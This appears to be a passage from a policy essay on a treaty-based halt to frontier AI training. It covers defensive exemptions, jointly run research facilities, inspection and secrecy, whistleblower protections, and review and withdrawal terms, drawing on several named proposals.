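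Developers can also get more from a model without more training by letting it work longer on each answer. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. A defensive site might therefore comply with every limit on training and still give its government a far stronger system than one would expect from the FLOP figure. The technical body would have to test what exempt models can do and reduce the permitted computation if they were stronger than expected. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability tests to adjust the FLOP limit over time in this way, but not to decide directly when development must stop.

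### A facility that rivals run together

If the weights must stay under outside control anyway, governments might go further and allow exempt work only at a facility they run jointly. Scientists from rival countries would work together there, so each government would have its own people watching every project. A large training run anywhere else would be a violation, even if its owner called it defensive.

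This would suit alignment research best, because the results are useful to every member and a government gains little by hiding a method that keeps AI under human control. Biodefence is harder, because a model that designs vaccines may reveal which diseases a country is poorly prepared for. Military defence hardly fits, since no army would let rivals watch it train the guidance system of an interceptor that might have to stop their missiles. In cyber defence, it would work for widely used software that everyone wants to repair, but not for secret government networks.

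Members could still cheat by stealing the model weights or by sending scientists to learn methods for a secret programme at home, much as Soviet weapons scientists learned to handle dangerous pathogens from the anti-plague system. The facility should have a limit on its chips too, because otherwise the host country could seize the most powerful training site in the world.

The political obstacles are larger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, and favors a partnership of the American government, its allies and Western companies. Such a partnership would do little to reassure China that American defensive work was really defensive. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a global project might need unprecedented coordination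 and could become powerful relative to any single member. A country whose participation the treaty required could also delay the project to get its way.

Much of this criticism concerns projects to build frontier AI. A small laboratory for alignment research would need less money and less trust, and would be a less tempting target. It could also start work before governments agreed on anything larger. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt, and a small joint laboratory might give governments practice for running one.

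### What inspectors would see

Inspection could expose secrets under any of these designs, but checking a purpose would expose far more than checking a quantity. Inspectors can check a quantity by counting chips and learning how long they ran, but to check a purpose they would need to examine training data and plans, which at a defensive site may describe the weak points of the country's own networks.

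Daley argues that monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can check that monitors learn whether it is complying and as little else as possible. He warns that even sparse data can reveal a lot when an analyst combines it with satellite images, hiring records and power use.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker thinks that chips that report how their owners have used them, without revealing the data, could reduce the remaining worries to a level that governments have accepted before. The technology still needs work, and a device that reports the size of a training run would not reveal whether the model was meant for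 protection. Baker's history also contains a warning, because early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

Secrecy is therefore another reason to rely on numerical limits wherever possible. Other governments can tolerate much doubt about what a site is doing if it has 31 chips. If it had 10,000, they would want to read everything, and the host would have the strongest reasons to refuse.

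Inspectors could check the purpose of research in some ways without reading military plans. Scher suggests that developers register their research plans in advance. An inspector could then compare the work with a specific plan instead of a vague claim to be defending the country, and unregistered work would be a clear violation. But it is hard to predict what a line of research will lead to. Scher also suggests limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data, to prevent models that could automate AI research. This limit might suit a model for spotting disease outbreaks, but a model for repairing software could not meet it.

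For suspected secret sites, the draft allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The chemical convention gives the inspected state no right of refusal, although Scher notes that no member has ever used its challenge inspection procedure. A halt with a defensive exemption should require governments to give up the right to refuse challenge inspections, at least at exempt sites, as a condition of getting the exemption.

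### Protecting people who speak up

Most of what outsiders know about Biopreparat came from insiders who had to leave their country to speak safely. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, bans retaliation, provides anonymous channels and voids any contract that would forbid reporting. These protections cover employees, contractors, suppliers and officials.

Scher would also offer informants money. An American programme for reporting financial crimes pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects, and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. The draft does not include rewards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could strengthen the system, but that governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

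That objection is strongest at a defensive site. An engineer who reports that a network defence project is building tools for attack may have to reveal genuine military secrets to prove it. Her government could call the report espionage, despite its promises in the treaty. One answer is to let the engineer report only the location, the number of chips and the registered purpose that the work contradicts. Inspectors could then look for the evidence.

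Whistleblowers also have to recognise a violation, and most of Biopreparat's staff knew too little to do so. Members of an AI halt should have to tell everyone at an exempt site its registered purpose, its limits and where to send complaints. Scher also proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. Scher accepts that a disciplined government could arrange false signatures, but each one would require another person to lie.

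### Review dates and the way out

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. The technical body could adjust the limits between conferences, and in an emergency its director-general could change them immediately for 30 days. The limits need to be adjustable between conferences because, after three years of even slow algorithmic progress, a fixed FLOP ceiling would allow 27 times as much effective compute.

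The more important choice for a defensive exemption is whether it continues or lapses when members cannot agree. The draft's executive council acts by consensus, so if an exemption continued until the council cancelled it, the country that benefits could block the cancellation. An exemption that lapses each year unless the council renews it is much safer, because the country has to keep persuading its rivals that the work is still necessary and still defensive. However, a rival could then end a useful project out of spite or as a bargaining tactic, so members might allow an existing project a few months to close down or move to a joint facility.

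Finke recommends a shorter term of five years for the whole halt, during which a new organisation would work out when governments could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions for relaxing them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. An expiry date is easy to verify and may make governments more willing to join. But Finke recognises that developers who expected the halt to end could spend the time preparing for a race. A defensive site would be an ideal place to do so, which is another reason to keep it small.

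The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, during which the departing country must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Their rule protects much better against a government that builds up its strength under an exemption and then leaves, but a government determined to leave might refuse to hand over the chips. As precautions, Scher and colleagues mention installing switches that would let each side shut down the other's clusters, and moving important hardware to third countries.

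None of these measures would recover a model that the departing country had already trained. Members would have to assume that the country still had a copy, so from the start they should limit exempt training to models they could tolerate a departing country keeping.
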